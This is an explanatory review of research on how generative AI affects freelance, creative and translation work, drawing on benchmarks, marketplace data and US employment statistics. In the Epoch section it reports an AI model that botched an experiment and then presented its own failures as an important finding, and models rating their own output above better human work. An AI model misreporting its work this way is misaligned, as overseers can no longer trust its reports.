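Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on complete jobs. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, ranging from logos and audio editing to architecture and game development. Each project included the brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000. AI agents received the same briefs and files. Three human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

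When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so its few successes were mostly cheaper jobs. Across all the agents, evaluators marked 46 per cent of the work as poor and 36 per cent as incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, advertising images, logos, report writing and code for interactive charts. People who sell that kind of work may therefore face competition from AI working alone sooner than one would expect from the overall percentage.

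Within just over a year, the best agent's score had risen from one project in forty to two in five. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 17.9 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic released the last of these models on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

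The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work such as local photography, jobs that require talking with a client, such as tutoring, and jobs that need a team. A score of 41.3 per cent therefore does not mean that AI can do two fifths of all freelance work. The score also counts only jobs that AI completes by itself, so a nearly finished design is a failure even if an illustrator could fix it in an hour and save a day. On the other hand, the evaluators could compare the AI's work with a professional's version. A real client has no such version and may have to pay somebody to check the AI's work, or risk accepting something worse.

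### One employer's own work

Fortune (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. In late 2025 models reached 7 in about 65 per cent of tasks, but their chance of reaching 9 never exceeded half, whatever the task's length. The same model could therefore be good enough for an employer who wants adequate copy for a product page but not for one who wants an excellent annual report.

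In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round of a test in which Epoch AI held models to the standard it expects of its own staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning studies. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria for human work on average.

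Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65 per cent also does not mean that AI has saved 65 per cent of the labour, since the criteria that models miss may be the hardest to meet. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of responses so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. A supervisor would have had to understand the experiment well enough to spot the mistake, then run it again.

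In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best average to 82 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent, although the two models were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Hong found that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but even they fell short of the staff standard. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better human work, so an employer could not safely leave the checking to them.

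Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The group now partly automates that task. Because the test excluded it, the absence of any pass slightly understates what AI can do. Epoch's decision also illustrates how an employer may adopt AI, handing over one task when the results become good enough while the person who used to do it keeps the rest of the job.

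AI can pass two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index but none of Epoch's tasks, because the tests have different thresholds. A freelance project in the index passes if a client would accept it in place of one professional's work. Epoch requires a model to meet every item on a detailed list, and its tasks often involve deciding what is worth doing as well as doing it. The index is the better guide to the market for one-off commissions. Epoch's test is more relevant to salaried research work, though it covers only a few tasks at one organisation.

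### Prices, hiring, rivals and skill

Experiments hold most things constant, including some that determine people's livelihoods, such as prices. Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much less it would cost to complete all the projects in their study if clients used AI wherever it succeeded more cheaply than a freelancer. They keep the list of projects and the freelancers' fees fixed. In a real market, freelancers might cut their fees to compete, and clients might order more work at the lower price.

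Effects on hiring are even harder to detect. In the Copilot experiment, Dillon and colleagues compared people with and without the software inside the same firm. If a firm had hired fewer graduates because of Copilot, the change would have applied to both groups, and the comparison would have shown no difference. The experiment also included only people who already had jobs. Finding an effect on applicants would require randomly assigning the software to whole firms, or records of who was hired before and after it arrived.

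These trials also could not show how many new competitors would enter a trade. If AI helps weaker writers most, as Noy and Zhang found, more people could offer acceptable copy and push rates down. Readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study compared one AI excerpt with one human excerpt, but a novelist may have to compete with thousands of AI-assisted books. If those books resemble one another, as the AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's study did, authors with an unusual voice might benefit, provided readers could still find them.

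The evidence on skill comes mostly from students and short studies. In the research that Kewenig and colleagues review, students tended to do better with AI and worse when they had to work without it, such as in closed-book exams. Another study found a similar decline in doctors' ability to detect disease. But people who practised writing cover letters with good AI-written examples later wrote better ones on their own, and a comparison of courses at a large American university found no significant effect of ChatGPT on grades. Kewenig and colleagues warn that it is too early for an overall verdict because of publication bias and differences in method.

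How people use the software also seems to matter. Programmers and students who handed over whole tasks lost understanding of the material, while some who used AI to support their own work kept it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support agents who used an AI tool but still wrote or approved every reply themselves. When the tool temporarily failed, these agents worked faster than they had before its introduction, which suggests that they had learned from its advice.

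## Data from freelance marketplaces and art, image and book platforms

Records from online marketplaces can show changes in prices, hiring and the number of rivals, all of which experiments mostly hold fixed. On Upwork, one of the largest marketplaces, clients post jobs such as designing a logo or writing a product description, freelancers around the world apply, and the site records who won the work, when it started and what it paid. Contracts are usually short, so clients can cut back by posting fewer jobs. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives this as a reason to look at marketplaces first, since conventional employment statistics may not reflect early use of AI.

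### Upwork's writers before and after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. The affected group sold writing, editing and proofreading, the work ChatGPT could most obviously do at launch, and the comparison group sold services that ChatGPT affected less. The economists excluded designers and artists from both groups because image generators had already begun to affect their work earlier in 2022.

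The study compared each freelancer's months after the launch with the same person's months before, which removes lasting differences such as skill. It then subtracted the change in the comparison group over the same period, which removes anything that affected the whole site, such as a Christmas lull. After both adjustments, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 per cent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. The average freelancer in the data earned around $200 a month on Upwork, so 5.2 per cent is about $10.

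The method assumes that writers and the other freelancers would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and Hui and colleagues found that the two groups had done so before the launch. To account for seasonal changes in demand for writing, they also compared writers with themselves in the same months a year earlier, and often found larger falls. They then repeated the analysis for designers, image editors and artists, using the release of DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as the starting point, and found that jobs fell by 2.1 per cent and earnings by 5.2 per cent. These results were almost the same as those for writers, despite the different technology, date and workers, which makes a coincidence less likely.

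The 2 per cent figure probably understates the lost work. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and those who did find work took 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together, these declines imply a fall nearer 14 per cent. The estimates probably differ because most freelancers start no job in most months, and the log-like scale that Hui and colleagues used doesn't convert reliably into percentages when so many values are zero. Their data also include only people whose profiles were still live in April 2023, so they omit writers who had already closed their accounts.

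ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison group. The estimate understates writers' losses if ChatGPT took some of that group's work, and overstates them if it brought the group new work, such as building chatbots.

### Which jobs clients stopped posting

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted the jobs clients posted on a leading platform rather than the jobs freelancers won. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for easily automated writing and coding work had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports a sample of 1.4 million posts between July 2021 and July 2023, with separate falls of about 30 per cent for writing and 21 per cent for software and web development. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived, according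 to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026).

Averages like these mix very different kinds of work. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million posts from another large platform, which asked to stay anonymous, into 116 groups by the skills clients requested. They labelled a group substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert, complementary if the work still needed an expert but the model could at least halve the expert's time, and unaffected if the model gave only limited help. The labels were based on what models could do in November 2022. GPT-4o did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked it.

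After the launch, posts in the substitutable groups fell by 7 per cent while posts in the unaffected groups grew. The substitutable groups were down by 25 per cent relative to the unaffected ones. Much of that shortfall is therefore growth that writers and translators missed, which would hurt newcomers looking for their first clients more than those with established clients. The result is based on only 12 substitutable groups, and the regression weights small and large groups equally.

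Individual groups changed much more. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59 per cent, those for property descriptions and other real-estate writing by 52 per cent, and those for translation between Western European languages by 23 per cent. Posts for AI-powered chatbots nearly tripled and those for machine learning rose by 24 per cent, but complementary work as a whole showed no clear change. The losses in substitutable work were concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last up to three weeks, which fits the idea that clients first stopped outsourcing small, self-contained tasks.

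The gains were in work that few displaced copywriters could take up at once, though some tried. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that transactions fell in both writing and programming after ChatGPT's launch, and that many freelancers who had sold text began to bid for programming jobs. ChatGPT had made it easier for them to write code, but also for everyone else.

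### Experience and good ratings

Hui and colleagues found that stronger freelancers were not protected from losses, whether strength was measured by past jobs, past earnings, the skill level that earlier clients had asked for, success rate, hourly rate or Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Freelancers who had earned more on the site tended to lose more, most clearly among designers and artists. Many of the other estimates pointed the same way but were too imprecise to rely on, so the evidence that the best freelancers lost most is weaker than the evidence that they were not protected.

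Teutloff and colleagues looked at the level of experience clients requested. The table shows their regression results, converted to percentage changes in posts relative to unaffected work.

| Experience requested | Substitutable work | Complementary work |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | −17% | −15% |
| Intermediate | −24% | −3% |
| Veteran | −26% | −4% |

The two small figures at the bottom right are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experience made little difference in work that clients could do themselves with ChatGPT, and the gaps between the three levels are within the margin of error. In work that still needed an expert, only job posts for novices declined. The theory that AI replaces beginners' knowledge and complements veterans' knowledge therefore fits only the second kind of work.

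Hui and colleagues offer some explanations for the losses among top freelancers. Weaker freelancers may have adopted AI sooner, and trials had already shown that it can narrow the gap between weak and strong writers. Better freelancers also charged more and did not cut their prices much, which made them expensive compared with a nearly free substitute. Skill may still help people move to other work. Teutloff and colleagues cite a study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan of a crowdsourcing site for designers, where less successful designers left as image generators arrived and more capable ones turned to more complex work.

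### Freelance demand up to 2026

Most of these studies use data that end in 2023, when the models were far weaker than today's. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) uses Upwork posts up to June 2026. Content writing fell from about 1.8 per cent of posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.3 per cent a year later, so its share was still shrinking more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Web development lost two percentage points over the same year. The largest gains were in mobile development and in video and animation, with the latter reaching 10 per cent of posts.

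Chin and colleagues also compared Upwork posts with ChatGPT conversations. Content writing accounts for more than 14 per cent of the conversations they classified, about eleven times its share of Upwork posts. Of the 63 categories of work they examined, 43 had either heavy ChatGPT use and a falling share of Upwork posts between early 2023 and late 2025, or light use and a rising share. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern, so direct replacement by ChatGPT is only part of the explanation.

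A rising share of posts on Upwork does not necessarily mean more work. Chin and colleagues report that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Total posts therefore fell, and a category could have gained share by shrinking more slowly than the rest.

The study's most hopeful finding concerns job posts that ask for AI skills or tools, or for somebody to improve AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52 per cent higher than for other projects in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days. The larger budgets seem to pay for more work at nearly the same rate, which still helps a freelancer who is short of hours. But the comparison is between different projects, and clients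 who want AI work may have bigger plans and more money. The researchers worked for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both benefit from the view that AI enlarges freelance projects.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks clients' spending using records from Ramp, an expense-management company where Stevens works. It covers firms that bought freelance work online in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Freelance marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

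Stevens estimates that the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from marketplace spending, compared with 30 cents in the next group. He takes the three cents as a sign of very large savings, which is right only if AI caused the whole cut. He selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some of them would have finished their projects and stopped buying by 2025 anyway. The heaviest users of freelancers had also spent unusually heavily in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so part of the later drop may be a return to normal. A firm that started employing a freelancer directly because it liked her work would also look the same in these records as a firm that had replaced her with AI.

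### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Marketplace data can measure lost commissions but not lost audiences. The best evidence on audiences comes from Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, with more than 100 million registered users. Viewing pictures there is free, and artists earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers, taking requests for particular pictures or selling printed collections, so they need people to notice their work.

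On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which produced anime-style pictures for as little as $10 a month. By November about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of new comics. The generator could produce an attractive illustration, but a character's clothes or guitar might change from one picture to the next, which spoils a comic.

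Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used that difference to compare illustrators, the affected group, with comic artists. They followed the monthly uploads of every artist who had posted before the launch, roughly 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists, until March 2023. The two groups' uploads had moved in parallel before the launch. Afterwards, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists.

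Only about 0.5 per cent of these established illustrators and 0.3 per cent of the established comic artists had adopted AI as their main tool. Illustrators who arrived after the launch posted nearly 90 per cent of the AI images. Illustrators who mainly used AI averaged 15 posts a month, while established illustrators averaged fewer than two. The competition therefore came mostly from newcomers, and the established artists' own productivity with AI had little effect on the outcome.

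Uploads fell by 14.3 per cent among illustrators who regularly linked their posts to shops or subscription pages, and by 9.4 per cent among other illustrators. The most prolific 1 per cent of artists cut back by about 15 per cent. The least prolific half posted about 7 per cent more, perhaps because they used AI for sketches or small corrections, which Pixiv's label for AI-generated work would not cover.

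Pixiv records when viewers bookmark a picture they like, so Kim and colleagues could count the new bookmarks each picture gained each month. After the launch, bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by about 30 per cent relative to comics, a larger fall than in output. AI pictures were evidently good enough to compete for bookmarks, gaining about 63 a month in the first three months after upload, against 75 for human-made ones.

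The 30 per cent figure may be somewhat too high as a measure of illustrators' losses. If viewers tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics, each bookmark that moved would lower the count for illustrations and also raise the count for comics, so the gap between them would grow by more than illustrators lost. Bookmarks for the two groups had also briefly diverged in August 2022, when a very large comics fair probably led comic artists to advertise their work.

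Kim and colleagues looked for direct evidence of crowding. Most art on Pixiv is fan art, and AI users posted far more pictures for some franchises, such as the video game *Genshin Impact*, than for others, such as the comic *Demon Slayer*. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A score of 0.5 means one new AI picture for every two pictures that artists used to post.

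Human-made illustrations lost more bookmarks in the more crowded franchises. The researchers estimate that a rise in the score from zero to 0.5 is associated with a further fall of about 45 per cent in bookmarks per picture. The same rise is associated with a further fall of only about 7 per cent in uploads, and a relationship that strong would arise by chance about one time in thirteen even if crowding had no effect. The evidence that AI images draw viewers away is therefore good. It is likely, but less certain, that artists posted less because of this. Some may instead have held work back to keep it out of training data, or put it behind a paywall, where Pixiv's public records don't include it.

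The artists most exposed to AI images also changed what they drew. They used fewer of the descriptive tags that AI users favoured, and they spread their work over slightly more franchises so that they would not lose their whole audience if AI pictures became abundant in one. Branching out may be difficult for an artist who has spent years building a following among the fans of one game.

These data cover only the first six months after the launch. In May 2023, Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI work, which may have eased the crowding. But comic artists were not affected only because one generator could not keep a character's clothes the same from panel to panel, and a model that can would expose them too.

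### Photographs, books and websites

Kim and colleagues summarise findings from other image sites. Peukert and co-authors found that photographers uploaded less to an image-sharing site when their pictures were included in AI training data, and Lin found that digital artists posted less when their platforms introduced image generators. Studies of such professional or highly productive creators report falls of 21 to 38 per cent, well above the average fall on Pixiv. Photographers who object to training may stop uploading even if their sales have not changed, so a fall in uploads alone doesn't show whether they are protesting or have lost customers.

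A novel, like a comic but unlike a single picture, needs characters who stay consistent from page to page, often for hundreds of pages. This makes a good novel harder to produce with AI, but people can still list bad ones for sale. A count of new titles would therefore be a poor measure of the competition authors face. Kim and colleagues applied a more useful test to franchises, which for books would be whether readers abandon existing authors in the genres where new titles increase fastest.

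AI systems can reduce the income of people who write for websites by drawing visitors away, even if readers still value their work. Many sites earn money from advertisements, and if an AI system uses a site's articles to answer a question, the reader may never visit. Suppose a site earns $20 per thousand visits and has a million visits a month. If AI answers replace a quarter of those visits, the site loses $5,000 a month, and its editor may commission fewer articles. Upwork and Pixiv would not record the lost visits, though the lost commissions might eventually appear as fewer job posts for writers.

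### From posts to livelihoods

Freelance marketplaces are a small part of the labour market. Even the firms in Stevens's sample, which all used these sites, did less than 1 per cent of their spending there. Average earnings of $200 a month suggest that many people on Upwork do not live on what they earn there. A 5 per cent fall in that income might be a minor loss for somebody with a salaried job but a serious one for a full-time freelancer with no other clients.

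Freelancers can also take their work elsewhere. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research in which freelancers bid on fewer jobs, applied for different kinds of jobs and in some cases left the platform. Hui and colleagues could not see what people earned outside Upwork. They cite earlier research that few freelancers use several sites at once and that clients seldom switch from online to offline hiring, which would mean that freelancers did not make up their Upwork losses elsewhere. But that research dates from 2017, and a writer who sees her category shrinking now has more reason to look for direct clients than writers did then.

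The economy was also changing in these years, and Wang and colleagues point out that a fall in demand for exposed work is hard to interpret if it partly reflects wider economic shocks. For example, a comparison group does not remove the effect of a cut in marketing budgets that puts copywriters out of work but does not affect accountants.

Finally, a client who posts a job may hire nobody or agree a different price, and counts of posts leave out the unpaid hours that freelancers spend looking for work. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, argues that market statistics miss this unpaid work. Suppose 100 posts attract ten applications each, and each application takes half an hour. Freelancers then spend five unpaid hours applying for each job. If posts fall by 21 per cent and people keep applying as often as before, each job attracts almost 13 applications, and freelancers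 spend more than six unpaid hours on them. AI can make applications quicker to write, and in Latif's model this partly offsets lower pay. But if applying becomes easier for everyone, clients may receive still more applications for each job.

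## Employment and wage statistics for artists, writers and translators

Marketplace records cover only people who sell their work through a particular website. Government surveys of employers and households cover a whole country, so they should better show how many people still earn a living from creative work. But two recent analyses of US government figures seem to contradict each other. One finds no clear fall in earnings among the artists most exposed to AI, while the other finds that creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs.

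### Artists compared with other artists

Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, followed artistic occupations from 2017 to 2024 and tested whether those more exposed to generative AI did worse than the others after ChatGPT's launch. Special effects artists and animators, for example, have an exposure score of about 0.54, and actors about 0.18. He used a survey of employers, which covers only employees, and the Census Bureau's American Community Survey of households, which also includes freelancers.

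Neither survey showed a clear fall in the relative earnings of the more exposed occupations. Most estimates were close to zero and some were slightly positive. Employment in these occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis but not others. Makridis told the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* that the standard errors were large, so the data do not rule out a modest loss or a modest gain.

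Hours changed more than earnings. In the household survey, Makridis found that artists in more exposed occupations earned slightly more in 2023, but this gain faded in 2024. Their hours rose from 2022 and stayed high. If an artist still earns $50,000 a year but works 1,900 hours instead of 1,800, annual earnings are unchanged but hourly pay has fallen by about 5 per cent. ChatGPT was released only a month before the end of 2022, so something else probably started the rise in hours.

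The exposure scores are also an imperfect fit for visual artists. They measure exposure to language models, but illustrators also compete with image generators that came out before ChatGPT.

Surveys by the polling company Gallup found that about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and that artists were more likely than other workers to use it for ideas. These uses mostly complement artists' work, which fits the earnings result. But a survey of working artists cannot measure how many clients have stopped commissioning them.

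### Jobs lost in the creative industries

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) counts jobs by industry and finds that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 over four years, including about 50,000 in the most recent year. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. The only comparable losses in modern US media came in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but there was no general recession this time.

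Politano does not claim to know how many of these losses AI caused. Media companies say little about their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. He considers the clearest sign of AI's influence to be that every part of the digital arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment was still growing.

The payroll figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) support the recent losses but not that contrast. The table gives seasonally adjusted jobs in thousands.

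| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | 348.0 | 328.4 | −5.6% |
| Publishing, including software | 903.5 | 880.0 | −2.6% |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342.8 | 327.6 | −4.4% |
| Specialised design services | 147.3 | 151.3 | +2.7% |
| Performing arts and spectator sports | 605.0 | 592.9 | −2.0% |

The first three industries lost about 58,000 jobs in total, close to Politano's figure for the year, although some of the publishing losses may have been at software companies. But performing arts and spectator sports also shrank, and design services, which include graphic design, grew. In-person entertainment may still have grown over the full four years, but in 2022 it was recovering from the pandemic, which would have produced growth regardless of AI.

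Recent payroll figures can also change substantially. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* put employment for that October at 390,000. The bureau has since cut that figure to 348,000, a revision more than twice the following year's decline. The lower figure is more reliable because the bureau corrects its survey each year against nearly complete tax records, but the latest figures may be revised again.

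### How both findings can be true

Makridis compares artists with one another, so he could not detect a decline that affected them all equally. If every artist's earnings fell by 5 per cent, he would find no difference in the change between more and less exposed artists. When a studio cancels a series, for example, the composer, animators and actors all lose work, whatever their exposure scores. AI could also cause such a decline. Politano notes that films and television are losing viewing time to amateur videos, which are increasingly made with AI, and actors can lose roles this way even though no software performs their parts.

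The two analyses also count different people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, the industry employed 39,270 producers and directors, 19,410 actors and 4,060 cashiers in 2025. If a cinema replaces its cashiers with ticket machines, employment in a creative industry falls without any artist losing a job. An illustrator on the staff of a bank belongs in Makridis's data but not in Politano's.

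Makridis's data end in 2024, while Politano's continue into the summer of 2026. If 50,000 jobs were lost each year, about 80,000 of the losses would have come after 2024. Average earnings also don't necessarily fall when jobs are lost.

Finally, the payroll survey leaves out the self-employed. If a film editor loses her staff job and starts freelancing, the industry's payroll count falls by one, but the household survey still counts her as a working editor, perhaps with a lower income. Such moves don't fully explain the decline in film, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information*, a separate series that includes many of the self-employed, shows film and sound recording jobs falling 15 per cent, from 532,600 in 2022 to 453,300 in 2025.

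Given these differences, Makridis's result is not evidence against the job losses. The losses also do not show that AI has hurt artists, because the industries had other problems.

### Strikes, streaming and production abroad

AI probably did not cause most of the job losses in film and television, given their timing. Employment in film and video production, a narrower category that excludes cinemas and music, fell from a peak of 289,100 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026. Monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) allow this fall to be divided into stages.

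| Period | Change in production jobs |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2023 | −55,700 |
| January to May 2023 | +16,200 |
| May to October 2023, during the writers' and actors' strikes | −45,500 |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | +28,700 |
| February 2024 to February 2026 | −47,600 |

The largest fall came in the first three months. ChatGPT was then no more than two months old and could produce only text, so it could hardly have replaced tens of thousands of film workers. The October peak was also about 40,000 to 50,000 jobs above the usual pre-pandemic level, after streaming services had spent heavily to compete for subscribers. Part of the later decline was therefore the end of a boom. Compared with February 2016, the industry had lost 49,000 jobs, or 21 per cent.

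The strikes explain the sharp drop in the middle of 2023, and employment recovered much of that loss when they ended. The bureau thinks they also contributed to the longer decline, but they were over by November 2023 and cannot easily explain why employment was still falling two years later.

AI is a more plausible cause of the 20 per cent fall after February 2024, since tools for making and editing video improved greatly in that period. Politano lists other possible causes, including Hollywood mergers and production moving abroad. Employment figures from countries such as Canada and Britain would help to test whether production moved. If film production jobs in either country rose as American ones fell, many of the American losses would be jobs that had moved abroad, whereas AI would tend to reduce employment in all three countries.

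Productivity figures don't show whether AI is replacing labour either. In 2023 American film and sound recording companies increased their output by 3.7 per cent with 14.8 per cent less labour. That year's strikes may explain this, because studios can keep selling finished films while a strike stops them making new ones. Labour productivity had fallen by 14.9 per cent in 2021, when crews were returning to work after the pandemic and many of their productions had not yet earned anything.

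### The long decline of newspapers and magazines

Publishing was losing jobs long before generative AI. The number of jobs fell from 842,300 in 1990 to 269,700 in 2022 and 229,500 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information*. These annual figures cover newspapers, magazines, books and directories, and include many self-employed workers.

The decline in publishing jobs has not accelerated since ChatGPT's launch. It averaged about 5.9 per cent a year from 2012 to 2022 and about 5.2 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, so the older trend could account for all of the recent losses. This does not prove that AI had no effect. Publishing lost only 1.5 per cent of its jobs in 2022, so the decline might have slowed without AI.

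This series also shows a loss of 40,200 jobs between 2022 and 2025, smaller than Politano's 70,000. His figure covers one more year, but at the recent rate another year would add only about 12,000. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the workers and companies covered.

Some of the lost newspaper jobs reappeared online. infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016) reproduces official figures showing that newspaper employment fell from 458,000 in 1990 to 183,000 in 2016, while internet publishing and broadcasting grew from about 30,000 jobs to 198,000. A reporter who moved from a newspaper to a news website would have changed industry but not occupation. If AI answers now draw readers away from those websites, writers could lose jobs that a count of traditional publishing does not include.

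### Google Translate and the jobs that did not appear

Translators have worked alongside AI for longer than artists and writers, and their employment grew for many of those years. Michigan Public (2024) cites official figures showing that the number of American interpreters and translators rose by 49.4 per cent between 2008 and 2018, while free translation software was spreading. But immigration and international trade were also increasing the need for translation, so the occupation might have grown faster without the software.

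The economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to measure this missing growth by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate's mobile app came out in 2010. They reported on VoxEU that translator employment declined where more people took up Google Translate. They also found that employers asked for fewer foreign-language skills in other occupations, for every language studied, including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

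A simple comparison of places could mislead, because a shortage of translators might itself lead people to use Google Translate more. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside influence that makes people in some places more likely to use the software but does not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They estimated the effect of Google Translate using only the differences in use that this influence explains. The method works only if the influence has no other effect on translators' jobs, which data alone cannot prove. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist.

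In an essay for the discussion forum Convoco, Frey estimates that without machine translation, about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023. The occupation could still have grown over that period, since these are jobs that were never created. The bureau counted 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, according to Slator, so the estimate implies that the occupation would otherwise have been more than a third bigger.

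The main objection to the study is that it measures use of the software by how often people in each area search for Google Translate. Gomes reports in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?* that Gabriel Fairman, who founded a translation-software company, thinks such searches do not reflect how the industry works. A search may come from a tourist or a pupil with French homework, and a translation agency can run millions of words through software built into its own system without anyone searching.

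If searches were only a noisy measure of use at work, the study would normally understate the effect. It could overstate the effect if searches also reflect something else that harms local translators. For instance, businesses in areas that adopt the internet quickly may search for Google Translate more and also hire more translators online from other places. Local translators would then lose work to distant ones, and the study might attribute their losses to the software. A sound instrumental variable would remove this problem, but the objection is still a good reason to trust the direction of the result more than the figure of 28,000.

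Evidence that does not depend on searches supports the same conclusion. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* uses records from a large freelance platform and compares languages instead of places. When Google introduced neural translation, the number of translation jobs on the platform fell considerably for the languages it covered. Standardised translation lost more work than creative translation, which is consistent with clients using the software in place of a person.

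### Translators' jobs and pay since 2023

In its last projection before neural translation had spread, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment of interpreters and translators to grow from 68,200 jobs in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026, Slator reported. Employment was slightly ahead of that path in 2023, at 78,300 jobs. By 2025 it had fallen to 73,900, according to the bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*. The bureau now projects growth of only 2 per cent, or 1,500 jobs, over the ten years to 2035.

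Nearly all of the recent fall was among the self-employed. They made up 32 per cent of the occupation in 2023 and 28 per cent in 2025, which implies their number fell 17 per cent, from about 25,100 to 20,700. The number of employees stayed at about 53,200. This fits the idea that freelance work is easier to cut than staff jobs, though the bureau's estimates for different years are not perfectly comparable.

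The Financial Times, using data on employees, found that staff translators' share of all American employment had fallen by almost 20 per cent from its peak. Growth in their numbers slowed sharply around 2010, when Google Translate took off, and turned into a marked decline over the past five years. The newspaper expects freelancers to have fared worse, and cites an index of online work in which new translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

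The Financial Times also reports that translators' typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy, for the first time. This seems to conflict with the bureau's figures, which put median pay in May 2025 at $60,170 for translators and $50,980 for all workers. The newspaper probably compared translators' pay with the economy-wide mean, which a few very high salaries raise well above the median. Translators can therefore earn more than the typical worker but less than the mean.

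Both sources show that translators' pay has fallen relative to that of other workers. Their median pay was 25 per cent above that of all workers in May 2016 and 18 per cent above it in May 2025. According to figures from Slator and the bureau, translators' median pay rose by 9 per cent in 2022, 6 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in 2024, but by only 0.4 per cent in 2025, which was less than inflation.

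These figures may understate what has happened to people who translate documents, because the bureau counts them together with interpreters, who work with speech. Many interpreters work in hospitals, courts and schools, where a mistake can be serious and the interpreter often has to be in the room. The bureau also expects video calls to increase demand for sign-language interpreters. If interpreters' jobs grew while translators' jobs fell, the combined total could stay much the same.

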